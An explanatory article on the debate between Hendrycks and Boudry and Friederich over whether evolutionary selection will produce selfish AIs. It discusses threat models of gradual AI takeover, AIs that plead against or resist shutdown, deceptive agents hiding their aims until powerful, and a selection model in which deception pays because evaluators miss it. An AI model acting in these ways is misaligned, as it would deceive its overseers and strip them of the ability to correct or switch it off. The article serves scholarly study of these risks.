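# "The selfish machine?": Boudry and Friederich's critique of Hendrycks's evolutionary argument for AI takeover

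## What did Hendrycks argue about natural selection and AI?

In 2023 the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that competition between companies and between militaries exposes artificial intelligence (AI) systems to natural selection, and that this selection will probably produce selfish AIs that displace humans. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied that people still choose which AI systems to build and copy, much as breeders choose which dogs have puppies, so selection need not make AIs selfish. Both sides agree that AIs reproducing outside human control would be dangerous.

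Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research organisation in San Francisco. According to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), in November 2026 Hendrycks called for a pause in training the most advanced models. His paper on evolution, *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, appeared as a preprint in March 2023. Boudry has since called it seminal in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), an essay for the magazine Quillette.

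Boudry, of Ghent University, and Friederich, of the University of Groningen, are philosophers of science. The first draft of their paper *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) appeared in a public archive in November 2023, eight months after Hendrycks's preprint. *Philosophical Studies* published the final version online on 24 September 2024, in a special issue on AI safety. In June 2023, Hendrycks's own centre, CAIS, had listed him as one of the issue's two editors, alongside the philosopher Cameron Kirk-Giannini. When the paper came out, an editor of the issue announced it in an online post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, saying they thought it exposed serious problems in the evolutionary idea.

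### Natural selection without biology

In 1863, four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". Boudry and Friederich point out that many such predictions assumed that evolution progresses towards perfection and that intelligent machines are the next step. They credit Hendrycks with dropping that assumption and starting from a rigorous definition.

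The definition comes from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. In 1970 Lewontin stated three conditions for natural selection in terms of organisms, with bodies and behaviours, parents and offspring. By 1985 he had reduced them to bare principles, which fit anything that meets them:

1. Variation: the individuals in a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance, which Hendrycks calls retention: later individuals tend to resemble the earlier ones they derive from.
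3. Differential fitness: some variants leave more copies than others.

Together, Lewontin's conditions are enough for natural selection in a minimal sense. Fitness here means only how much a variant gets copied or kept relative to others, not its quality or strength, so a mediocre program that nobody can get rid of is very fit.

Hendrycks supports the claim that biology is inessential with an equation that George Price published in 1970. It says that the change in a trait's average from one generation to the next equals the covariance of the trait with fitness, divided by average fitness, plus a term for any change introduced during copying. Suppose a company runs ten AI agents, five of them hard to switch off. In the next round it runs three copies of each of those five and one copy of each of the rest. The covariance is 0.5 and the average fitness is 2, so if the copies are perfect, the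 share of agents that are hard to switch off rises by 0.25, from 50% to 75%. The calculation doesn't involve genes or any wish to survive. It also doesn't specify which traits correlate with fitness in a given population. That is an empirical question about the environment, and most of what Hendrycks fears depends on the answer.

Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Early browsers such as Mosaic and Netscape Navigator showed simple pages. Later ones added video, tabs and pop-up blockers. Users moved to the browsers that served them better, and developers copied the features that worked. Internet Explorer lost its users and reached its final version in 2022, while Chrome's rivals now imitate it.

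Hendrycks expects AI systems to meet the condition of variation, one of the three, because customers want different things. He predicts that individuals will adapt a general model to their own needs, corporations will want agents that maximise profit, and militaries will want agents for defence. These agents could differ in their goals, their picture of the world and their ability to plan. Since he expects many AIs, he rejects the scenario in which a single, nearly omnipotent AI escapes from a laboratory overnight.

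Hendrycks argues that retention does not require literal reproduction, so AI models can meet this condition without having offspring. Ideas pass from one generation to the next without chromosomes, and Price's equation requires only some similarity between one iteration and the next. That similarity exists when a developer modifies last year's model, or when an AI imitates another AI or designs its successor. Even developers who train a new model from scratch usually reuse the architecture, data and training environments that worked before. He thinks rapid progress is compatible with retention because it fits many small steps of inheritance into a short time.

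The third condition is met in the market, where some AIs get copied or imitated more than others. Accuracy and low cost help an AI spread, but Hendrycks also lists less desirable traits that do. An AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that is useful. A firm is also more likely to keep an AI that is built into its daily operations than one that is easy to deactivate.

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can satisfy these minimal conditions. Their quarrel is with what Hendrycks goes on to infer.

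### From selection to selfish AIs

Hendrycks's argument has two premises. The first is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and that AI development lacks the conditions under which it produces altruism instead. The second is that natural selection may be a dominant force in AI development, because competition may weaken the measures people take to keep AIs safe. If both premises hold, the most influential AIs of the future will probably be selfish. When laying out the argument, Hendrycks writes that evolutionary forces "could" have this effect, but in the closing pages he states more strongly that "AIs will likely be selfish."

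Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an individual's own information, often at the expense of others, whether or not the individual intends this. One of his examples is male lions, which often kill cubs fathered by other males because a lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate. By one estimate, infanticide accounts for a quarter of cub deaths. The males bear the cubs no malice, but a gene for kindness to all cubs would leave fewer copies of itself.

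Hendrycks's definition of selfishness covers a wide range of AI behavior. An AI behaves selfishly if it pretends to share its developers' aims until it is powerful enough to pursue its own. A chatbot that pleads with its user not to turn it off also behaves selfishly, whether or not it feels anything, because the plea makes people more likely to preserve it. Hendrycks also counts an AI that imitates a dead relative and makes its user emotionally dependent, an AI manager that lays off thousands of workers in the name of efficiency, and an AI that automates a job without any concept of what a human is. He notes that in many of these cases the AI is not the sole cause of the harm, so a developer could not remove the selfishness by adjusting how one model is trained.

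In an appendix, Hendrycks separates selfishness from the traits that people usually fear in AI. An agent that hoards power may lose to one that uses its resources to create allies. The second agent may do better if its allies differ slightly from it, so that a rival cannot exploit the same weakness in all of them. If the group is in danger, the agent may spread more of its information by sacrificing itself to save the others. Selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's sense therefore need not involve power-seeking or self-preservation, although he expects both to be common.

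This broad definition makes the first premise easier to defend, but it also makes the conclusion less alarming than it sounds. AIs could behave selfishly in this sense, by taking over jobs and charming their users, without any of them wanting to rule. Boudry and Friederich are concerned with the narrower idea of selfish drives, meaning an agent's unconditional aim to survive, gain resources and dominate. They read Hendrycks as predicting these drives, which is fair to his worst cases, in which deceptive and power-seeking AIs outcompete the rest, but his definition doesn't require such drives.

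Evolution has also produced altruism. Vampire bats regurgitate blood for hungry members of their group, and sterile worker ants spend their lives serving a queen. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms behind such behaviour would not extend to advanced AIs' dealings with humans. Reciprocity is worthwhile only while each side has something to offer. Once AIs are far more capable than people, he thinks, they would gain about as much from cooperating with humans as humans now gain from cooperating with ravens. Kin selection favours helping a relative when the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the helper's loss. Humans and AIs have a relatedness close to zero, whereas AIs copied from one another may be nearly identical, so kinship would if anything make AIs favour their own kind. Selection between groups rewards cooperation inside a group but also hostility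 towards outsiders, as among chimpanzees, and humans might well be the outsiders.

### How selection might come to dominate

Lewontin's conditions establish that some selection takes place but not how strong it is, as Hendrycks acknowledges. He expects selection pressure to be intense if AIs adapt quickly, if there are many different AIs, or if economic or international competition is fierce. He also argues that competition has already eroded safety, and that people who select AIs under competitive pressure have little real choice.

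Hendrycks shows how the pressure might build by telling what he calls a less optimistic story about the future. It begins with companies delegating work to AI agents as the agents become faster, cheaper and more reliable than people at one task after another. Companies that delegate outcompete those that do not, just as a clothing maker with industrial looms would outcompete one that insisted on hand looms. Managers also give the agents looser instructions. Instead of asking an agent to make a layout more efficient, a manager might ask it to find new ways to make money.

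Agents also differ in their side-constraints, the rules they must not break while pursuing a goal, and agents with weaker constraints have more ways to succeed. Hendrycks compares them to businesses. A business that can steal trade secrets or deceive regulators without getting caught has an advantage over one that refuses on principle to commit fraud. Because people cannot follow an AI's internal workings, they judge it by its results. They then copy the most successful agents, including any whose harmful or illegal methods have gone unnoticed.

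Oversight weakens as this goes on. AIs make the world faster and more complicated, and people short of time pass more important decisions to them. Companies come to depend on particular systems and can no longer switch them off without great cost. AIs also reproduce much faster than humans, who take nine months to produce a child and about twenty years to raise it. An AI can copy itself at will, and Hendrycks suggests it might adapt in hours as much as living things do in hundreds of thousands of years. That would leave people little time to notice a bad trait and breed it out. Eventually, deceptive and power-seeking agents make up most of the AI population, and humans are like gorillas, whose survival depends on a more intelligent species that bears them no particular ill will.

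Hendrycks offers this as a speculative story and acknowledges that the depth of the consequences is hard to predict. But he does not regard the risk as mere speculation, because he considers natural selection certain once Lewontin's three conditions hold. The story also requires misconduct to be profitable and go undetected, which those conditions do not guarantee. A population of AIs could meet all three in a market where customers and regulators usually catch fraud, and agents with weak side-constraints would then disappear.

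### The contrast with instrumental convergence

Boudry observes in Quillette that most commentators who imagine AIs subjugating humanity rely on a different argument from Hendrycks's, called instrumental convergence. It holds that survival, resources and power help with almost any goal, so a sufficiently intelligent agent will seek them whatever it ultimately wants. The computer scientist Stuart Russell sums it up as "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." This argument concerns the reasoning of an individual agent and could apply to a single AI with no rivals or ancestors. Hendrycks's argument requires a population, but it could apply to AIs that do not reason about their own survival at all.

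Hendrycks's account of AI takeover can also lead to different predictions from earlier ones. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips takes over the world to make more of them. Hendrycks doubts that such an AI would get far, since it would have to compete with other AIs that don't have such a senseless obsession. He expects humans to lose control gradually, through the combined effect of many AIs, and he considers selection a more robust mechanism than the training flaws that many earlier accounts relied on.

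Boudry partly shares that preference. He thinks selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures, while instrumental convergence rests on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are linked. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also consider it an open question exactly how strong the argument from instrumental convergence is. They cite J. Dmitri Gallow, who found that some of the traditional arguments for it may fail within standard decision theory, at least if one assumes total ignorance about an AI's goals.

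Boudry and Friederich exclude instrumental convergence from the scope of their paper. Their objections concern only natural selection, so even if they are right, an AI might still resist being switched off because that would stop it from finishing its work.

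## Why do Boudry and Friederich say selection need not make AIs selfish?

Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's inference from natural selection to selfish AIs. Their argument runs in five steps:

1. Lewontin's conditions require some variants to reproduce more than others, but they don't specify why.
2. Selection tends to produce selfish drives when it is blind, meaning that no foresighted agent chooses which variants reproduce.
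3. When a foresighted agent does choose, selection favours the traits that the agent wants, and those may include obedience and gentleness.
4. People choose which AI systems to develop, release and copy, so the selection of AIs is mostly not blind.
5. AI development can therefore meet Lewontin's conditions without making AIs selfish.

Blind selection tends towards selfishness because a wild animal's number of descendants depends largely on what it can secure for itself. An instinct for staying alive and gathering resources helps in almost any environment, so it has evolved many times. The well-understood exceptions, such as parents that risk their lives for their young, come from kin selection. A breeder chooses which animals reproduce, so an animal that looks after itself well won't necessarily leave more descendants. A dog may get to the food before every rival and still have no puppies,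 because its owner doesn't want more dogs like it.

Price's equation gives the same result in numbers. In the earlier example, the company made more copies of the agents that were hard to switch off, and their share rose from 50% to 75%. Suppose it instead runs three copies of each agent that is easy to switch off and one copy of each that is hard to switch off. The covariance is now −0.5, and the share of agents that are hard to switch off falls from 50% to 25%. Selection is equally strong in both cases but pushes in opposite directions. Hendrycks treats only the intensity of selection as an open question. If Boudry and Friederich are right, its direction is open too, and intense selection for docility would produce very docile AIs.

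### Two meanings of "natural selection"

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of equivocating between two meanings of "natural selection". When he argues that AIs will undergo it, he relies on Lewontin's minimal definition, under which breeding poodles counts as natural selection. When he argues that it produces selfish creatures, his evidence comes from lions, cuckoos and other wild animals, which evolved by blind selection. Each claim is plausible only under the meaning he uses for it.

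In an appendix to *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Hendrycks explains why he dropped the distinction between natural and artificial selection. He quotes the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's remark that it "is not of theoretical importance within biology itself". Godfrey-Smith made the remark in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007), a paper about how to define the process. The distinction hardly matters for that purpose, since a good definition has to cover both kinds. Godfrey-Smith adds that preference and choice are important causes in many cases of selection, whether or not humans are involved.

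Predicting which traits will evolve is a different task from deciding whether a process counts as natural selection. In the same paragraph, Godfrey-Smith writes that selection can act on directed variation but may then explain less. His paper supports Hendrycks's claim that AI development counts as natural selection, but not the further claim that the resulting AIs will be selfish.

The charge of equivocation is justified against the argument as Hendrycks usually states it, but it doesn't refute him outright, because he has another reason for ignoring the distinction. He thinks competition leaves companies and governments little freedom in what they select. If he is right, people merely pass competitive pressure on to the AIs, and their involvement gives little protection.

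### AI development in a Darwinian space

Lewontin's conditions can hold to different degrees, so Boudry and Friederich also ask how Darwinian AI development is. They use the idea of a Darwinian space, which Godfrey-Smith introduced in the 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Each axis of the space is a feature that an evolving population can have to a greater or lesser extent. In a review of the book, Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011) describe several of these features, including how faithfully offspring inherit traits, how much variation there is, how directly individuals compete to reproduce, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck.

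Populations that score highly on all these dimensions are paradigm cases of Darwinian evolution, and others are marginal. The cells of a worker ant meet the minimal conditions because they vary, divide and resemble their parent cells, but Sterelny points out that they have very little potential to evolve into anything new. Boudry and Friederich count most computer viruses as marginal because they don't mutate, even though some spread faster than others.

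AIs may differ from organisms in their source of variation. In living things, new variants come from mutation and from the mixing of genes in sex. Proofreading and repair generally keep the mutation rate in complex cells to no more than one per ten billion base pairs copied. Boudry and Friederich complain that Hendrycks doesn't make clear what the source of variation would be for AIs. It could be copying errors or changes that designers make on purpose. The changes may also differ in size, since organisms mostly evolve through small genetic variations, whereas engineers can throw out a design and start again.

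Inheritance also works differently in AI. In paradigm cases of natural selection, it is vertical, from a few parents to their offspring, so lineages form a branching tree. AI companies also borrow from their contemporaries, which is horizontal inheritance, and from older systems that are not direct ancestors of their own. Open-source development makes this easier. The borrowing tangles the branches, which Boudry and Friederich argue weakens natural selection.

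Boudry and Friederich consider direction by intelligent agents the most important dimension. Engineers direct the process when they decide which variants to try, and people direct it again when they decide which to keep. Boudry and Friederich think the second decision matters more, because even if the variants arose at random, a selector who kept only the gentle ones would end up with a gentle population.

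Boudry and Friederich take the dimension of direction by intelligent agents from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who adapted Darwinian spaces to human culture in 2017. The reviewers don't list it among the dimensions in Godfrey-Smith's book. Dennett's axes run from bottom-up to top-down design, from random to directed search, and from little comprehension to much. He described culture as "de-Darwinizing", a term that Godfrey-Smith had used for populations that move away from the paradigm. For example, the cells of an animal's body no longer compete as their free-living ancestors did, except in cancer.

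The change of axes matters because Godfrey-Smith wanted to explain why some populations can evolve complex adaptations and others cannot. A population can be far from the paradigm and still acquire traits that harm people. Bacteria, for example, often exchange genes horizontally, which is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. Tangled lineages and large leaps in design are therefore weak evidence that AIs won't be selfish, and the argument depends almost entirely on who does the selecting. The framework also doesn't specify how much human direction is enough to prevent selfish drives. *Mental Evolution* (2017), a review of Dennett's book, similarly complains that his account of culture lets nearly every interesting parameter of natural selection vary, so its empirical content is sometimes hard to determine.

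### Domestication

Darwin began *On the Origin of Species* with animals and plants that people had bred. He first discussed methodical selection, in which a breeder aims for a particular result, and then unconscious selection, in which people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. He discussed natural selection only after that.

Boudry and Friederich compare AI development to this kind of breeding. They note that biologists usually consider a population domesticated if people control which animals breed. If the animals escape and choose their own mates, they go feral and blind selection takes over again. House cats are at best half domesticated by this test, since most roam unsupervised and choose their own mates.

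Dogs show how far selection can move a population away from selfishness. Many breeds are meek and obedient because people killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, a process that meets all three of Lewontin's conditions. What evolves depends on what the breeders want, and people have also bred some fighting dogs, such as pit bulls, to be vicious towards other animals or towards strangers.

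By the same test, Boudry and Friederich judged the AI systems of their time to be domesticated. GPT-4 wasn't producing GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making slightly altered copies of itself. Some developers use genetic algorithms, which imitate mutation and selection, but people still decide which of the resulting programs to launch. In a February 2025 essay about the paper, Boudry added that companies rush to correct chatbots that encourage suicide or urge journalists to leave their spouses, so such behaviour makes a system less fit.

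Boudry and Friederich warn that a "domesticated" AI is not necessarily safe. If an army keeps choosing its most lethal AI systems for further development, those systems are domesticated, because people fully control their reproduction, but they are also deadly. *Self domestication and the evolution of language* distinguishes a "conditions" view, on which a domesticated species is one that another species controls, from an "outcomes" view, on which it is one that has the typical traits of domesticated animals. Boudry and Friederich take the first view, so calling an AI domesticated implies nothing about its temperament.

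The comparison with breeding also simplifies the history of domestication. According to *Seeking consensus on the domestication concept*, the ancestors of dogs and cats first evolved to be less stressed near people, without benefiting or harming them. That doesn't require anyone to choose which animals breed. Biologists still disagree about where domestication starts. Kohl (2025), in *Domestication is adaptive evolution in response to human use*, objects to a recent definition under which bed bugs and house sparrows are domesticated but racehorses are not. The lesson for AI is that something can depend on people without being controlled by them, as house mice live off human food without anyone selecting them for it.

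Even when people do the selecting, they may get traits they did not choose. Alvarez Tostado Reyes, Juárez-Barrera and Bueno-Hernández (2026), in *The concepts of "domestication" and "artificial selection" and their significance*, explain that unconscious selection preserves the traits people care about along with others they never considered, so it can change a breed in ways no breeder intended. They argue that it may have been even more significant than methodical selection, and they read Darwin as placing both on a continuum with natural selection. Boudry and Friederich mention unconscious selection only briefly, but it complicates their argument. A company that keeps whichever AI sells best is choosing with some foresight, yet it may know little about the other traits it is keeping.

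In one respect, AIs may be easier to domesticate than animals. Boudry points out that dogs still bite and cattle still struggle at slaughter, because blind selection gave their ancestors an instinct for self-preservation that thousands of years of breeding have not erased. He suggests modeling AI on a cow from one of Douglas Adams's comic novels, which wants to be eaten and recommends its best cuts to the diners. AIs don't descend from wild animals, so developers may have less to remove. But language models learn from text written by evolved creatures, and could pick up some of our habits.

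### Selfish genes and cocker spaniels

The word "selfish" causes further confusion because biologists also apply it to genes. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), Richard Dawkins described genes as if they schemed to make more copies of themselves. Bodies die after one generation, but copies of a gene can last for a very long time, so it can be useful to ask which genes benefit from a trait. This selfishness is a metaphor, and selfish genes can produce altruistic animals.

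Boudry and Friederich point out that the selfish-gene metaphor works just as well for domesticated animals. One could say that the genes of cocker spaniels manipulate breeders by producing floppy ears and soft fur that humans can't resist. This isn't strictly wrong, but it adds nothing, since we already know that people bred spaniels to be cute. Treating genes as selfish agents is mainly useful when no real agent is doing the selecting. Saying that simple AI programs trick people into copying them would be just as uninformative. So even if AIs carry "selfish" information in Dawkins's sense, they won't necessarily be selfish individuals.

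### What each side means by "selfish"

Hendrycks's broad definition, however, is about spreading information, not about motives. He calls even a worker bee that dies defending her hive a "selfish information carrier". The definition also covers AIs whose charm makes people reluctant to destroy them, much as in the story of the spaniel.

Boudry and Friederich use "selfish" literally, to describe drives that an AI could have only if it understood its own situation. A chess program "wants" to win only in a figurative and very limited sense, because it has no conception of itself or of how people trained it.

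The same behaviour can count as selfish under one definition but not the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) cites Boudry and Friederich and argues that people select AIs for usefulness, which makes them submissive or sycophantic and "the opposite of selfish". Hendrycks also expects selection to favour flattery, because an AI that tells users what they want to hear may spread even when this is bad for them in the long run. By his definition, such an AI is behaving selfishly. The 2026 paper also concludes that we should not worry about AIs wanting to enslave or exterminate humanity, whereas Boudry and Friederich say only that nobody has yet made a compelling evolutionary case for selfish AIs.

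This mismatch weakens their objection. Docile dogs are good evidence that selection by people need not produce a drive to dominate, but poor evidence against Hendrycks's broader claim, because a docile and lovable creature can spread its own information very well. Boudry and Friederich call this kind of selfishness innocuous, and they are right about spaniels. But people also choose products that harm their users. Hendrycks's examples include technologies that become more addictive by removing the controls that would let users consume less.

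Hendrycks is partly to blame for the confusion. His introduction departs from his own definition by explaining "selfish" as having "no motivation to cooperate with humans", which is a claim about motives. His most frightening predictions, that AIs will seek power and manipulate their overseers, also sound more like products of a drive than side effects of being useful. He needs a reason to think that selection by people would favour such traits, and the examples of lions and cuckoos don't provide one. The objection is much weaker against his prediction that people will come to depend on AIs too heavily to switch them off, because that could happen even if the AIs were perfectly docile.

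### Self-improving and feral AIs

Boudry and Friederich argue that even if humans lost control over AI reproduction, blind selection would not necessarily follow, because AIs intelligent enough to redesign themselves could plan their own evolution. Such AIs would decide which new features to develop and which to discard, much as human breeders and engineers do. Boudry and Friederich ask why a superintelligent AI would submit to a "bumbling process of blind and unguided evolution" when it could design its successors from scratch.

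They see this as the continuation of a long trend. Humans and their livestock now make up more than 96% of the mass of all mammals, and people control much of that livestock's evolution. In culture, too, people increasingly design their laws and musical instruments instead of letting them evolve. If intelligence has already reduced the role of blind selection this much, greater intelligence might reduce it further. Boudry and Friederich describe these thoughts as tentative and speculative.

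The argument is not very reassuring for humans. Domestication was reassuring because people did the selecting and wanted gentle animals. A self-improving AI would also select with foresight, but by its own criteria, and nothing guarantees that those would favour us. Foresight within each lineage also doesn't end competition between lineages. In Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026), selection still operates among lineages of AIs that design their own descendants. Boudry and Friederich accept that we must take seriously the possibility that self-improving AIs will outcompete humans, and claim only that blind selection would not be the cause.

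Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about what would happen if selection were blind. If AI systems began to copy themselves without human supervision, as computer viruses do, and the copies varied, these feral AIs might compete for computing time and money. After many generations of this, Boudry and Friederich would expect AIs with animal-like drives, which might seek dominance and fight attempts to switch them off. A person could also set up such a contest on purpose. They cite a scenario by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos in which an army tries to breed the ultimate soldier by walling off ten thousand square miles, filling them with millions of robots and letting the winners of their battles reproduce.

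Writing the paper brought Boudry's and Friederich's views closer together. Friederich, who had been much more worried about AI than Boudry, now worries less that evolution will produce selfish AIs, though he still fears other routes to disaster. Boudry now takes the evolutionary route more seriously than he did before he read Hendrycks.

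## Could market competition favour selfish AIs even when people do the choosing?

Boudry and Friederich's argument assumes that the people who choose AI systems can act on their own preferences. In an appendix to his paper, Hendrycks argues that competition often leaves them little choice, even when they have formal authority. A company picks the system that will keep it in business, and an army picks the one that might win a war. He claims that "nearly all industrial AI development is proceeding by natural selection".

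Market competition is Hendrycks's strongest defence, because it grants that people do the choosing. Developers who breed selfishness out of their AIs may make them less competitive and lose the market to a less careful rival. People may also act too late. Hendrycks compares AIs we already depend on to the internet, which nobody could now shut down and redesign to be more secure.

His clearest example is war. Suppose commanders see a 10% chance that giving their AI weapons more autonomy will make them lose control of the weapons, but are certain to lose the war if they hold back and the enemy does not. They may knowingly take the risk. Boudry and Friederich rely on the foresight of the people who select AIs, but these commanders foresee the danger and still choose weapons they would rather not build.

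Hendrycks also claims that competition has already eroded safety. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion using explicit rules that engineers could inspect. Two decades later AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, but its decisions were much harder to explain. Large language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not planned. Within days of ChatGPT's release, users got it to produce instructions for building a bomb. Hendrycks observes that researchers used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them.

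This history shows that AI systems became harder to understand, but it is weaker evidence that competition caused this. Deep learning worked better than hand-written rules, so a company without rivals might have made the same switch. Deep Blue was also safe largely because it could only play chess.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Boudry and Friederich respond by pointing to two technologies that became safer despite fierce competition. Airlines compete for passengers who care a great deal about safety, so they investigate accidents thoroughly and publish their safety records. An airline that neglects safety can go out of business. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal settlements that followed contributed to the company's bankruptcy.

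Some early critics of nuclear power predicted that competition to build cheap reactors would lower safety standards. Instead, standards rose over the decades, and nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents. The critics also feared that civilian programmes would spread nuclear weapons. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that this happened in some early cases, but point out that governments have also offered help with peaceful nuclear technology to dissuade other countries from building weapons.

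Hendrycks also uses aviation, but to argue for regulation. The US Federal Aviation Administration must approve new aircraft before they enter service, and he reports that deaths in US commercial aviation fell by 95% in twenty years. He adds that aviation's rules are "written in blood", since regulators learned from crashes, and he wants rules for AI in place before disasters happen.

The two sides disagree less here than they seem to. Boudry and Friederich say that competition need not reduce safety if consumers want safety, regulation is strict and companies are liable for harm. Their cases show that safety can improve in competitive markets under those conditions, but not what competition does without them. In 2023, Hendrycks found little government oversight of AI.

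Consumer preference may also protect people less well from AI than from unsafe planes. A plane crash harms the customers on board, but someone who uses an AI to deceive others may profit while the people deceived are harmed. Nuclear power is a closer parallel, because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. But nuclear regulation is so strict that some analysts cited by Boudry and Friederich think it has held the industry back.

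Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that AI is much more general than nuclear technology. Nuclear regulators can focus on well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, and on a few critical steps towards a bomb, such as uranium enrichment. AI could cause harm in many unrelated ways, from helping to make bioweapons to concentrating political power, and regulators may not foresee them all. Boudry and Friederich accept that this could make AI hard to regulate, but see no reason why it would favour selfish drives. They expect a general system to face more testing, by more people, against a wider range of requirements.

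That answer works against the idea that generality itself makes AIs selfish, but it is less convincing as a prediction about safety. Many selectors can reward the same bad trait, and selectors who rely on a test reward whatever passes it. Hendrycks cites Volkswagen, which installed software that changed how its engines ran during emissions tests. The US government meant to reward clean cars but rewarded cars that passed the test. Volkswagen's engineers had foresight and worked in a regulated industry, and the result still harmed the public.

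### A worked example

The Price equation can also show what happens when different people do the choosing, or when nobody does. In this invented example, 20 of 100 AIs are hard to switch off, and copying is faithful. As before, the change in the share that is hard to switch off equals the covariance divided by average fitness. The table gives that share after one round of copying under three conditions.

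| Who or what drives the selection | Copies of each AI that is hard to switch off | Copies of each other AI | Covariance | Average fitness | New share that is hard to switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers screen out AIs that are hard to switch off | 0.5 | 1 | −0.08 | 0.9 | 11% |
| Customers keep what is costly to remove | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.08 | 1 | 28% |
| AIs copy themselves without human control | 2 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 1 | 40% |

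When developers do the screening, 10 of the next 90 AIs are hard to switch off, so the share of such AIs falls from 20% to 11%. When customers decide, it rises to 28%. Customers keep these AIs because replacing them would disrupt their business, even though nobody wants an AI that resists removal. People choose in both cases, so human choice alone doesn't determine whether the trait spreads.

In practice, developers and customers would both influence which AIs remain in use. Suppose developers screen the AIs first, and customers then keep them at the rates in the table. Developers would have to remove about 36% of the AIs that are hard to switch off in every round just to hold those AIs' share at 20%. If they removed fewer, the share would grow despite their efforts to reduce it.

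An accounting program can be hard to switch off because a whole company relies on it, even though the program has no wish to survive. Customers who choose such programs therefore favour selfish behaviour in Hendrycks's broad sense, but the example gives no reason to expect selfish drives.

### Cowen's request and Harris's model

In April 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen complained in a blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans? Model this!*, that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions through purely verbal arguments. He asked for a formal model that accounts for people copying and recommending the AIs that please them, at least early on. Cowen doubted that this would favour ruthlessness, since he doesn't look for ruthless research assistants himself. He also wanted the model to include contracts like those between an employer and an employee, which reward an agent for doing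 what the other party wants. If AIs shirked completely under such contracts, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form of selection.

In April 2026, Kenneth Harris of University College London published a model that covers part of this request. In his model, AIs design their own successors, and an AI's fitness is the amount of computing power that people give its descendants. A successor may have little in common with its parent, so the possible designs form an endlessly branching tree in which no program appears twice. People can refuse to run a design, but they cannot control which designs an AI proposes.

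Harris proves that fitness need not rise steadily under these conditions, because a program that does well now may design poor successors. In principle, fitness could even fall to zero. A lineage's long-run success depends on the average fitness of its descendants, compounded over the generations.

Harris adds two assumptions to guarantee improvement. There must be an upper limit to the fitness that programs can reach, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Locked copies preserve earlier successes while other branches of the tree produce new designs. Almost the whole population then ends up close to the highest reachable fitness.

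Harris next supposes that an AI's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its success in deceiving the people who evaluate it, and that AIs pass on each trait independently. Suppose an honest AI scores 10 for capability, while a deceptive one scores 8 for capability and 3 for deception. With a total of 11, the deceptive AI gets more computing power even though it is less capable. In the long run, given the same two assumptions, selection drives both traits to their highest reachable levels.

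This result is a problem for Boudry and Friederich because the model includes the features they expect to weaken blind selection. The AIs' designs change in large, directed steps, and people control reproduction. Selection still favours deception because the people allocating the computing power cannot tell it apart from usefulness.

But much of the result comes from the assumption that deception raises an AI's fitness. If evaluators caught enough deceivers and cut off their computing power, selection would work against deception. The people in the model also never change their behaviour in response to the AIs, and the AIs do not communicate or react to one another, which rules out both learning by the evaluators and the contracts Cowen asked about. The result does not depend on selfish drives, since Harris treats the programs as mechanisms and avoids attributing intentions to them.

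Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computing task, instead of human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the task, but they would no longer gain from fooling a person. Even high fitness across the population would not guarantee safety if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

### Can selection produce deceptive AIs?

Hendrycks thinks deception could spread even if people tried to select against it. In a large population, a few AIs might behave well until they had enough power to resist their operators. People would be less likely to switch these AIs off than openly dangerous ones, so deception would become more common. He compares this with human societies, which have punished aggression for thousands of generations without eliminating it. Aggressive people often restrain themselves when they might get caught,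 so they still pass on the tendency.

Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, so the argument risks being circular. They also say that a Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and successfully selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect this. They accept that deceptive AI might cause a catastrophe in some other way, but say that this would not be an example of natural selection.

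The charge of circularity works if an AI deceives people as part of a plan to protect its own interests, because such a plan needs a motive, but not if the deceptive behaviour arises without one. Without any plan, the green tree pit viper evolved to look like a vine to the birds it eats. Similarly, people might keep an AI because its mistakes happen to look like good answers, before it has any motives to hide. Hendrycks would still have to explain how such an AI could come to want power.

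The demand for a gradual build-up is harder for Harris to meet. He shows how deception could accumulate, but only if evaluators keep rewarding it, and real developers can change their tests when they discover a problem. Changing the tests protects them only from traits they can detect, so the dispute depends partly on how well people can detect traits that an AI's behaviour under test doesn't reveal.

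Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?* (2026), goes further and denies that language models deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth with misleading patterns on its wings has no idea what it is doing, but the future numbers of its genes depend on the deception. Boudry argues that a deployed language model has nothing comparable at stake. In his view, a model that appears to deceive is imitating deceptive humans, just as a chatbot that declares its love only appears to be in love.

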